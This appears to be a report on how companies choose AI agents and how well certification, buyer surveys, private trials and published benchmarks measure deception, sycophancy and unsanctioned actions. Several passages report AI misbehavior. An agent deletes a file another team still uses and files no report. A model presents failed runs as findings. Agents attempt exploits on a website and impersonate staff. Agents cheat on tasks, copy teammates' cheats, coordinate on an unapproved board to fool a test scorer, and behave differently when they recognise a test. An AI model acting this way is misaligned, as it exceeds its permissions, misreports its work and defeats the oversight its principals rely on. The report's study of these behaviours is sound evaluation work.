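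AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business discourages lenient certification, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. This does distinguish AIUC from the rating agencies, which did not insure the bonds they rated. How much it helps depends on AIUC's share of the losses. Suppose AIUC would earn $50,000 by certifying and insuring a doubtful agent, with expected claims of $200,000. If AIUC bears all the claims, it expects to lose $150,000 and should refuse. If other insurers bear 90% of them, AIUC expects to pay $20,000 in claims and make a profit of $30,000. It is unclear how much of the risk AIUC keeps.

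The reply also assumes that certified vendors buy AIUC's insurance. Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) says the insurance "can be paired" with the standard. If a certified vendor has no policy with AIUC, a bad certificate harms only AIUC's reputation. Sycophancy also produces few insurance claims, so the founders' argument gives AIUC no reason to test for it.

AIUC has ties to Anthropic. Mindgard reports that one of Anthropic's founders invested in AIUC's first funding round, and Neely reports that one of AIUC's founders was Anthropic's first product hire. Neither fact shows bias, but buyers may want to know about them when they compare an agent built on Claude with one built on a competitor's model.

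AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest and says that certificates should never replace a customer's own judgment. In October, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, partnered with AIUC on an assurance certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*) that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). This partly answers another of Zeltser's criticisms, that the standard rested on AIUC's authority alone, but it would not resolve the conflict between testing agents and insuring them. A simple improvement would be to have an independent laboratory repeat a random sample of AIUC's tests and publish any differences in the results.

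### The four questions

| | Deception | Sycophancy | Unsanctioned agent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name the behavior? | Yes, as a harmful output | No | Yes |
| Does it ask for test evidence? | Yes, but not specifically on false reports | Only if the vendor lists it as a risk | Yes, from tests of tool calls |
| Does it allow the buyer to compare vendors? | No common score | No | No common score, though audit reports may help |
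| Does it attach a consequence to failure? | The vendor must fix problems before certification | No | The vendor must fix problems before certification |

After each quarterly test, a certified vendor should document the results and track its fixes, but the requirements don't specify a failure rate at which it would lose the certificate. A buyer can set its own limit in its contract. For example, it could require the vendor to send the results of every retest within ten days, and reserve the right to suspend the agent if it fails more than 1% of the scenarios on unsanctioned actions.

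## How private companies choose between AI vendors

Private companies can write any limit they like into a contract, including one on how often an agent takes unsanctioned actions. But they seldom publish their scoring sheets or contracts, so most of the evidence on how they choose is indirect and comes from surveys, sellers' marketing and the few trials that organizations have described in public.

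In surveys, business buyers say they care most about accuracy and security. Some also worry about agents acting without authority, but the surveys' published findings don't cover deception or flattery by a model. Trials on a buyer's own work provide much better evidence, although a trial that grades only the finished work will miss a lot of bad behavior.

### What buyers say they want

The largest of four surveys from 2026 is Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI*. The polling company asked 3,003 US managers how important 12 factors were in deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms. At companies with at least 5,000 employees, 78% of managers called the accuracy and quality of outputs very important, 75% said the same of security, privacy and data handling, and 73% of legal, risk and compliance requirements. Each figure has a margin of error of 4 points, so the order of these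 three is uncertain, but all were far above total cost, at 52%.

Okta's *Survey* (2026) covers AI agents specifically. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports what executives at some of the world's largest companies told the venture capital firm a16z. *Your enterprise customers don’t know how to buy AI* (Yen, 2026) summarizes a survey by another investment firm.

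| Survey | Respondents | Sponsor's interest | Main answers | Option closest to the three behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | 3,003 US managers | Sells access to business survey panels | Accuracy, security, compliance | Accuracy |
| Okta | 150 IT and security decision-makers | Sells software that controls access | Data leaks, agents with too much access | "Unauthorized agent actions" |
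| Wang and colleagues | 100 executives, not randomly chosen | Has invested in OpenAI | Better capabilities; established suppliers | Trust |
| Yen | 123 senior executives and managers | Invests in business AI companies | Connected tools, initiative, expertise in the buyer's field | Low tolerance for errors |

A manager who calls accuracy very important may well include honesty in that, such as whether an assistant claims to have done work it hasn't. But the usual accuracy tests use neutral questions, so they would not detect false reports or flattery.

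The wording also varies between surveys. Morning Consult combines accuracy and quality in one option, while AlphaSense's *The 2026 State of AI for Business and Finance* separates them and puts accuracy first. Jitterbit's *‘AI Accountability’ tops list of enterprise requirements for new AI tools* reports that 47% of respondents called "AI accountability" the most important factor when evaluating tools. Jitterbit, which sells automation software, defined the term to include security, auditability and guardrails. A respondent who cared only about security could have chosen it, so the 47% doesn't measure demand for agents that stay within their instructions.

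In Okta's survey, unauthorized agent actions ranked as a concern below data leaks (selected by 83% of respondents) and excessive access (80%). When renewing expensive software, 17% said that controls on agents would be a significant requirement. Another 59% expected such controls to have a strong positive influence on their decision, and 22% expected a moderate one.

These figures suggest that buyers will consider what agents are authorized to do, but Okta has an interest in the result. It promotes a protocol for controlling agents' access, and in its write-up it cites the same answers as evidence of demand for agent controls in general and for that protocol. Okta recommends narrower permissions, central revocation and better logs. A vendor could supply all three without measuring how often its agent misuses its access.

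"Trust" has a similarly narrow meaning in the a16z survey. About 80% of companies are comfortable using models hosted directly by the developers, up from about 40% in March 2024, and Wang and colleagues cite this as a sign of growing trust. This is mostly trust that developers such as OpenAI won't leak company data, and a company can have it without knowing whether the model flatters its staff.

What buyers say can also differ from what they do, which Morning Consult partly checked by asking about recent changes. Among the largest companies that had changed their AI set-up in the past year, 49% gave better quality or performance as a major reason, 48% security and 22% lower cost. Cost may matter more once companies see their bills, since Constellation Research's *Here’s what we learned about AI projects from enterprise buyers so far* describes executives' "sticker shock" at their AI spending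 in the first half of 2026.

### Demand for agents that don't wait

The executives in Yen's survey wanted AI that completes work from start to finish without waiting for a person. Some said earlier tools had failed because they "were not proactive enough".

This demand could put the safest designs at a disadvantage. In the experiments by Qu and colleagues, the coding product that stopped to ask before continuing overstepped far less than its competitors. A buyer who judges products by how rarely they interrupt would rate it lower for the feature that kept it within its instructions.

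The same executives compared AI to an intern, capable but in need of oversight, and had almost no tolerance for errors in finance, legal work and compliance. They probably want agents to work independently on routine tasks and to be more restrained where mistakes are serious. A vendor can offer both by letting the customer decide which actions need approval. The customer would still have to test whether the agent follows those settings when an instruction is vague or a deadline is close.

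### How closely buyers look

A third of Yen's respondents said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and try new tools. The market is also fragmented, and 69% of the tools that respondents mentioned came up only once.

Some companies take a shortcut and buy from a familiar supplier. In the a16z survey, 65% of companies preferred established suppliers when those suppliers had a suitable product, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler procurement. A buyer learns something from a long relationship about how a supplier handles complaints and security, but much less about a new agent, particularly if the supplier has built it on another company's model.

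Another shortcut is to ask a chatbot. Channel Dive reports that in an AI Revenue Institute survey of 521 business decision-makers, more than three-quarters used AI to review vendors' documents, and more than half had dropped a vendor from a shortlist after AI identified a shortcoming.

A chatbot can find a contradiction between a sales brochure and a privacy policy in seconds, but it can't observe an agent's behavior by reading about it. It may also be sycophantic. Ed Wu, co-founder of a technology advisory firm, told Channel Dive that chatbots sound authoritative but that challenging a recommendation can produce "a pretty quick walkback." A chatbot should change its answer if the challenge is sound, but if it does so only because a purchasing manager prefers another vendor, the manager gets flattery that looks like an independent second opinion. The comparison would be fairer if the manager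 removed the vendors' names and didn't state a preference.

### Testing on the buyer's own work

Yen's respondents wanted proof that a product worked on their own messy data before committing to it. This is sensible, because vendors' claims about agents "often exceed proven outcomes", according to the research firm Verdantix's *Strategic Focus*.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has published an unusually clear example of such a trial. It wanted to know whether AI could do its employees' jobs, but a company could use the same method to choose between vendors. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how the October 2026 round worked:

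1. Epoch chose 11 realistic tasks in five areas of its work, including graphic design, short research reports and data center research.
2. It gave each of six models about as much context as a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account.
3. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.
4. Epoch graded the output against the standards it uses for human work.

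*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. The paper warns that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had submitted it.

Epoch then tried six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees.

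A high rank on a general index therefore doesn't show that a model can do a particular company's work. Epoch's small set of tasks can't show how well the models would work at a law firm or a hospital either, so each company needs to test them on its own tasks.

A trial can also show which tasks a product already does well enough. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A company could similarly buy an agent for one job and not use it for others.

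In an earlier, smaller trial, a researcher at Epoch AI tried three tasks on the best agents available for 30 to 60 minutes and looked at where the agents fell short. They failed all three tasks. A company with no testing team could do the same before a sales meeting, though three tasks can reveal only common problems.

Trying several products matters because people compare a tool with those they have used before. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which Microsoft Copilot's net promoter score, a measure of willingness to recommend it, fell by 48 points among software developers after they tried Cursor. Switching is also realistic for many large buyers, since 81% of the companies in the a16z survey were testing or using at least three model families.

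### What Epoch's method would miss

Epoch's trial tested work quality well, but a buyer who wanted to screen for deception, sycophancy or unsanctioned actions would have to change it.

Graders can find some false statements by reading the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could generate) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This may have been an honest error. Epoch's staff caught it because they knew how such an experiment should work.

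False claims about how the work was done are harder to spot, so a buyer would need to add a criterion for them and check the model's claims against the log of files it opened.

A company could also check an agent's claims by giving it the original brief from a finished project and comparing what it reports with what staff eventually established. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar test by Epoch, in which agents had to find a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The article, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", reports that the agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

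Sycophancy would rarely show up, because the models worked alone, with no manager to tell them which conclusion to reach or object to a correct answer. To test for it, a company could run the analysis tasks twice, as in the benefit-claims example, the second time with a note in which a senior employee supports the weaker option.

Unsanctioned actions may not show in the finished product either. An agent with its own Google account could produce an excellent chart and also email a stranger to ask for data. Giving agents separate accounts was a good precaution and would make their actions easier to trace. But in normal use an agent might share an employee's account, with access to many more files and contacts, so the buyer should also test it with copies of those.

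Eleven tasks are also too few for behavior that is uncommon but serious. If an agent oversteps in 5% of tasks, independently each time, the chance that it behaves perfectly in all 11 is:

0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57

The buyer would therefore see no problem more than half the time. Repeating the tasks would help, especially with small changes to the instructions. Software could check the logs for forbidden actions, so people would only have to grade the quality of a few runs.

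### From the trial to the contract and monitoring

A trial result protects the buyer only until the product changes, unless the contract refers to that result. Suppose a lender buys an agent that assembles loan applications. In the trial, the agent marked a payslip as verified without opening it in 2 of 400 applications, and the lender accepted that rate.

The contract promises 99.9% availability, so the lender has a claim if the agent is down for more than about nine hours in a year. A security warranty covers leaks of applicants' data, and an indemnity covers specified claims by other people, such as copyright infringement. After an update, the number of unopened payslips rises to 20 in 400. None of these three promises gives the lender a remedy, because the service is still available and secure and nobody has sued.

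A promise about behavior could limit such false verifications to 1%, describe how the lender will sample them, and let the lender repeat the trial after each update. Microsoft already requires AI suppliers to disclose types of error and define acceptable margins, so a large private buyer can ask for something similar. A small lender that accepts a developer's standard terms would have less bargaining power and might have to rely on a short contract that is easy to leave.

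The lender would also have to look for failures. If 2% of the agent's verifications are false, checking 150 at random each month would give the lender a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Monitoring of any kind seems uncommon. About 70% of Yen's respondents said they did not measure AI's impact. Companies that did measure it tended to use business results, such as the 38% of support tickets that one agent "deflected", meaning that the customers didn't go on to a human employee. The deflection rate is useful for measuring workload but risky as a measure of quality, because an agent could raise it by telling customers that their refunds were on the way when it hadn't requested any.

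### Whether incidents change what companies buy

After Replit's agent deleted a customer's records in 2025, careful buyers had good reason to ask coding vendors about backups and permissions. It is harder to show that such incidents make buyers change vendors.

The AI market is growing quickly, so sales figures alone wouldn't show whether an incident had hurt a vendor's sales. In Morning Consult's survey, 84% of companies with 1,000 to 4,999 employees expected to spend more with their current AI providers over the next year. If total demand grew by 50% and an incident cost a vendor a tenth of the sales it would otherwise have made, its sales would still rise by 35%. A good study would compare the vendor's renewals with those of similar vendors before and after the incident.

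The surveys contain some indirect evidence, but neither links a particular incident to a lost sale. In Okta's, 69% of respondents said security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents, though a company that delays buying any agent is not rewarding the vendor whose agent behaves best. Buyers who use chatbots to vet vendors may also learn of incidents they would otherwise have missed, and many of them say they have dropped vendors over shortcomings they found this way.

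AI agents sometimes affect people who are not customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report on three events in October 2026 involving a company called Trajectory Labs. During a third party's alignment evaluation, AI agents attempted exploits on Epoch's website and impersonated staff, but they obtained no private data.

Epoch could publish a report and tighten its security, but a website owner can't cancel a subscription in response to an attack by someone else's agent. The agent's operator might even be satisfied if the agent completed its task. Buyers will therefore put less pressure on vendors over harm to outsiders than over the deletion of their own customer records, unless the outsiders can recover their losses from the buyers or the publicity embarrasses the buyers.

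### Alignment as a selling point

Developers advertise their models' good behavior. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as the most intelligent and best aligned in the world. Alignment generally means that a system acts as people intend, so the claim could cover being honest, avoiding flattery and respecting instructions. A buyer would need to know which of these OpenAI measured, how it tested competing models, and whether the result applies to the product it would be buying.

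On the GPT-6 Astra launch page, Niko Grupen of Harvey, a customer that sells AI to lawyers, says that in early tests the model pointed out unsupported assumptions. Another customer, the trading firm Jane Street, reports that the model achieved a top result on its internal coding benchmark. OpenAI chose these statements to promote its product, so they are weak evidence of how the model compares with others. They do show that some companies run private tests and that at least one of them values a model that challenges what it is given.

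A law firm could check Harvey's observation by planting 50 unsupported assumptions in old case files, asking several products to draft advice, and counting how many of those assumptions each product flags. The firm should also include some sound assumptions, because otherwise a product that flags every assumption would get a perfect score.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, leads with professional work and lower costs. Safety and alignment come near the end, after cybersecurity and just before pricing. That order fits what buyers say they look for. However, one launch page can't show how OpenAI's salespeople talk to large customers.

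Buyers have reason to be skeptical of labels. *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026 Report*, by the software company ChapsVision, found that 84% of business leaders surveyed had encountered products sold as agents that were sophisticated chatbots, and 88% said this had damaged their trust in AI broadly. ChapsVision sells competing products, so it benefits from this complaint. If the findings are right, though, misleading marketing also hurts honest vendors' sales, because buyers who can't tell the products apart start to distrust all of them.

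### The four questions

Okta's survey includes unauthorized agent actions. Deception and sycophancy are not among the leading criteria in any of the surveys, although some buyers may include them under accuracy or trust. A buyer running a trial can add all three to the grading criteria.

A trial on the buyer's own tasks gives direct evidence about the finished product, provided the buyer tests the version it will use. Many companies lack the time for a trial. Those that run one will mostly learn about the quality of the work unless they also check logs, vary the opinion the user states, and include enough tasks to catch uncommon failures.

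A buyer can compare vendors by having each one attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. Epoch did this when it gave six models the same 11 tasks. But the results reflect one organization's work and standards, so another buyer can't directly compare them with its own results.

A private buyer can penalize a vendor for failures by choosing another product or declining to renew. The threat is credible, since 36% of the largest companies in Morning Consult's survey said they might replace a main AI platform within a year. But buyers will put this pressure on vendors over deception, sycophancy or unsanctioned actions only if they have measured these behaviors or already been harmed by them.

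## Scores that would let buyers compare models' behavior

A private trial produces results that only one buyer can use. If an outside tester measured every developer's models in the same way and published the scores, buyers would have a shared starting point and could cite the scores in tenders and contracts. Buyers can now get a rough score for how often agents cheat or overstep their authority. Sycophancy scores are less developed, and hardly anyone publishes comparable figures on whether agents report their own work accurately.

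### What testers measure now

**Cheating.** In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent took an unsanctioned action with no attacker involved. It had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared, and it deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

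Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, four open-weight models in 16.6% to 44.1%, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined took banned shortcuts. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Asking that question comes close to testing for deception, and a buyer could easily add it to a trial.

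**Guessing.** Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that models answer from memory. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines the hallucination rate as the proportion of wrong guesses when the model does not know the answer. At maximum effort, the setting that lets a model reason longest, the rate is 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

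The model with the lowest cheating score guesses on more than half the questions it can't answer. That may not matter to a buyer who wants an agent to manage files, but it should matter to one who wants a legal reference tool.

The hallucination rate is also easy to misread. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
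| Model A | 600 | 236 | 164 | 236 / 400 = 59% |
| Model B | 300 | 350 | 350 | 350 / 700 = 50% |

Model B has the better rate but gives 114 more wrong answers, because it answers fewer questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra resembles Model A in its relatively high factual accuracy, which only Claude Fable 5.2 exceeds. Buyers should therefore request both figures, or the benchmark's combined index, which penalizes a wrong guess more than declining to answer. Neither figure shows whether an agent reports its actions truthfully.

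**Sycophancy.** Gray Swan also has a sycophancy benchmark, on which Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0%. Before using any such percentage, a buyer needs to know what counts as sycophantic. For SycEval, a benchmark published in 2025, Stanford researchers put mathematical and medical questions to a model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, objected to the answers, and counted how often the models gave way. The models did so in 58% of cases, made up of 44% in which they moved from a wrong answer to a right one and 15% in which they abandoned a right answer (the figures are rounded). The 15% is the more useful figure for a buyer worried about flattery, because penalizing the 44% would favor models that stick to their wrong answers.

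**Harmful content.** MLCommons, an industry consortium, released the AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. It has 24,000 prompts, half of them hidden from developers, in 12 categories of hazard such as violent crime and hate. Evaluator models check the replies, and each system gets one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent". The benchmark covers none of the three behaviors, but its hidden prompts, fixed rubric and grades that non-specialists can understand are close to what a purchasing department needs. MLCommons began work on a reliability standard for agents in 2025, which could bring its testing closer to covering unsanctioned actions.

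**Tests between developers.** In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it studied from either company except OpenAI's o3. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in its hallucination tests, while its own reasoning models declined less often and made more errors. Each company knew how to run its tests and had no reason to flatter the other, but both had a reason to stay on good terms, and each knew the other's models less well than its own. The exchange produced useful findings but no common score, and no other developers took part.

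| Measure | Who pays | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's cheating test | Gray Swan, which also sells private tests to developers | 20 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI, Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot |
| AISI's cheating study | The UK government | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| AA-Omniscience | Unclear how much comes from developers | Several, including OpenAI and Anthropic |
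| SycEval | University researchers | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| AILuminate | MLCommons, whose members include Google, Microsoft and Nvidia | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others in the first release |
| The 2025 exchange | Each developer paid for its own tests | Anthropic and OpenAI |

The names of the smaller developers in Gray Swan's row come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

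### What a purchasing-grade score needs

A score that decides who wins a contract has to withstand a complaint from a losing bidder, which is a higher standard than a researcher has to meet to publish an interesting result.

The tester has to define cheating in advance. AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. CAISI, the US testing center, also counts some behavior that breaks no explicit rule, so the same model could get two different cheating rates from the same transcripts. Gray Swan's score has a related problem because it combines fooling a scorer with crossing a boundary. A buyer whose agent will never face a scorer cares mainly about boundaries. Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment, so that buyer can look up the relevant ones.

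The tester also needs a reliable way to detect the behavior. AISI used a language model to read the transcripts and warns that the model may have missed cases, so AISI's figures are lower bounds. NIST gives a similar warning about CAISI's search for cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tries to avoid this problem by building detectable loopholes into coding tasks, so that software can record when an agent uses one. This makes counts of the planted loopholes' use far more reliable, but the software might miss other shortcuts.

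Evaluators' **independence** is harder to secure. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that questions remain about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies. Its signatories say that leading AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators or give them other significant business, and that payment should not depend on the findings.

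Gray Swan meets some of these conditions better than others. It pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it sells private evaluations to developers and is building 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also tests. OpenAI appointed Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter to its board in 2024, and OpenAI's models now hold the top four places in the cheating test. These facts don't make the scores wrong, but a losing bidder's lawyer would certainly bring them up. A second tester could answer most of the suspicion by repeating some of the runs.

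**Hidden test items** keep developers from training on the answers. Gray Swan keeps its items private, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test sets more weight in its general index in September to prevent gaming. But testers usually reach a closed model through the developer's servers, so the developer receives every prompt. The tester therefore needs the developer to agree not to keep the prompts, and needs new items periodically in case it keeps them anyway.

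Finally, the tester has to run **the version and settings that the buyer will get**. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, it switched off the filters that normally block unsanctioned hacking, to see what the model would attempt without them. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model made such attempts more often than two earlier OpenAI models. That result is important for judging the model, but it overstates what a customer with the filters on would experience. A score can also make a product look better than it is, since a vendor may quote a result at maximum effort and then sell the product at a cheaper setting.

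### How many runs it takes

Agents don't behave the same way each time, so a tester has to repeat the runs. The smaller the difference the buyer wants to detect, the more runs the tester needs.

Take GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. By the usual convention, the buyer accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the true rates are 0.8% and 4.1%, the number of independent runs needed for each model is about:

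(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.008 × 0.992 + 0.041 × 0.959) / (0.041 − 0.008)² ≈ 340

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The same formula gives very different answers for other pairs:

| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) compared with | Independent runs needed per model |
|---|---:|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | Fewer than 10 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | About 120 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) | About 340 |
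| GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) | About 16,000 |

A modest test can thus identify a bad model, but ranking the best ones costs far more.

These are counts of *independent* runs, and repeats of one scenario are not independent. The correlation ρ measures how alike the repeats are. It is 0 if repeats of a scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they always give the same result. With *m* runs of each scenario, the effective number of runs is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

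Suppose ρ is only 0.1 and a tester runs each of 25 scenarios 20 times. The 500 runs are worth 500 / 2.9, or about 172 independent runs. However many times the tester repeats them, 25 scenarios can't be worth more than 25 / 0.1 = 250 independent runs, so reaching 340 requires more scenarios. Running 96 scenarios five times each, for a total of 480 runs, would be enough.

According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. If that is the usual 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. If GPT-6.2 Astra's score is based on as much information, the 3.3-point gap between the two models has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the gap falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both models attempted the same scenarios, so comparing their results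 on each one might show whether the difference is real. Until then, a buyer should treat the two as close and both as much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Even a perfect test record gives buyers limited assurance about rare but disastrous actions. If an agent completes 3,000 independent runs without deleting a database, the buyer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, an agent handling 10,000 jobs a month could still delete ten databases. No affordable benchmark can rule this out, so the buyer needs backups and restricted permissions whatever the score.

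### Objections to relying on scores

**Models may recognize that they are being tested.** Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during a test that it suspected it was being tested. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test, its measured failure rate is its true rate multiplied by the share of tests it fails to recognize. A model that recognizes 90% of tests and has a measured failure rate of 0.8% would have a true rate of 8%, the same as a model that recognizes none and has a measured rate of 8%. Recognition could therefore reverse a ranking, and the most capable models may be the best at recognizing tests.

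Probably the hardest objection to answer is that a model may behave differently when it notices it is being tested. Testers can build scenarios from real work, clutter included, and report how often a model mentions being tested, but they will miss a model that notices and doesn't say so. Buyers can also check their own logs, which laboratories lack. If a product misbehaves in 1% of tests and an audit finds misbehavior in 6% of ordinary jobs, the buyer should believe the audit.

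**Developers may train to the score.** South Korea's government used Artificial Analysis's general capability index when it evaluated homegrown AI models. 서 (2026), in *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?*, reports that Motif 3 got the highest index score of the entrants, 47, but was eliminated in the overall evaluation amid a dispute over "benchmaxing", or tuning a model for a benchmark at the expense of its general performance. If sales depended on a behavioral score, developers would have the same incentive to tune for it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is already hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

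Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, warns users about reward hacking by GPT-6.2 Astra and calls the model "pretty misaligned", although it has the best cheating score on Gray Swan's list. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will value. If he is right, any benchmark with an AI grader could underestimate its cheating. But he bases his view on his own use and other users' comments, gives no failure rate, and may be counting behavior that Gray Swan doesn't. His judgment shouldn't outweigh a controlled test, but it is a good reason for a second tester to try the model on different scenarios.

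Training to a score isn't always bad, either. If a developer responds to a poor result by training its model not to cheat on thousands of varied tasks, buyers get a better model. The harm comes from training that fixes only the tested cases. A tester can tell the difference by adding new kinds of scenarios and checking whether the improvement carries over. The tester would also have to run older models on the new scenarios so that this year's scores could be compared with last year's.

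**A product's prompts and tools change how the model behaves.** In the experiments by Qu and colleagues, changing the coding product around a model affected how often it overstepped by far more than the 3.3 points between OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models in Gray Swan's test. (The two sets of tasks differ, so this is only a rough comparison.)

An agent's behavior can also depend on the agents it works with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with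 2% of the others.

A company that buys a team of agents could therefore see much more cheating than it would expect from a single agent's score. For example, in July about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board during a cybersecurity test. Faisal reports that they were looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

The objection is correct, but a model's score still has a limited use. A hospital choosing among ten products can use the published scores to drop the seven built on the worst-scoring models, then spend its testing budget on the other three. AIUC-1's tests of finished agents could help with that testing if they used the same tasks and scale for every agent.

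### Why system cards rarely compare

Developers already publish much about their models' behavior in system cards. A developer can test a model before release, read its internal reasoning and watch thousands of its own employees use it, which few outsiders can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the company's internal use of the model and has a page headed "Blocker Deception", so at least one large developer reports on deception as a separate topic.

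Differences in how developers test their models can make the scores on their cards meaningless to compare, even when each developer's choices are reasonable. Suppose one developer reports deception in 2% of conversations and another in 5%. The 2% might come from a sample of ordinary use, where most conversations give the model no reason to deceive anyone, and the 5% from tasks designed to tempt the model. The second model could easily be the less deceptive one. The developers may also have used different graders, tools and effort settings, or given their models different instructions.

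A card is better for comparing a developer's new model with its old one, if the developer ran the same test on both. Buyers can also use a card to decide which weaknesses to test. For example, if it shows that a model sometimes claims to have finished work when a tool has failed, the buyer can disable a tool during the trial to test for this.

### What a buyer can ask for today

A buyer can combine the published scores with a small test of its own. Suppose a county wants an agent to manage its shared files. Its request to bidders could read:

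1. State the exact model and effort setting that the county will receive.
2. Give that model's result on a named independent test of cheating or unsanctioned actions, with the number of scenarios and the confidence interval.
3. Run the finished product on the county's 100 sample tasks and hand over the full logs.

The county would reject a model only if its whole confidence interval lay above 10%. Claude Opus 5.5, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, would pass. Gemini 3.8 Flash would almost certainly fail, since its score is more than 50 percentage points over the limit. The county would award no points for a lower published score among the models that pass, and would choose between them by their results on its own tasks.

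This works for unsanctioned actions because an outside score exists and the county can check the logs. For sycophancy, the county would first have to check what the benchmark counts. For false reports, it would have to rely on the logs from its own 100 tasks.

Gray Swan's cheating test covers only 20 models, so some bidders will have no score. The county could let them pay a tester to score their models, provided the tester used the same hidden scenarios and published the result whatever it was.

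## Whether buyers' demand could create a common measure

A county makes a better purchase if it asks bidders for a cheating score. If thousands of buyers asked for one, developers would have a reason to improve their scores and testers could find customers. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), a paper on AI assessment in the Global South, argues that when governments require relevant tests, each major purchase becomes a "demand signal" for local evaluators. It predicts that this approach will survive political cycles better than standalone AI laws.

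The argument has five steps, and each depends on the one before:

| Step | What could break it |
|---|---|
| Buyers ask for a score | Few buyers name the behaviors they want measured |
| Sales depend on the score | Price, capability or habit decides the purchase |
| Developers compete on the score | They tune their models to the test |
| Testers get funding | Each buyer waits for someone else to pay |
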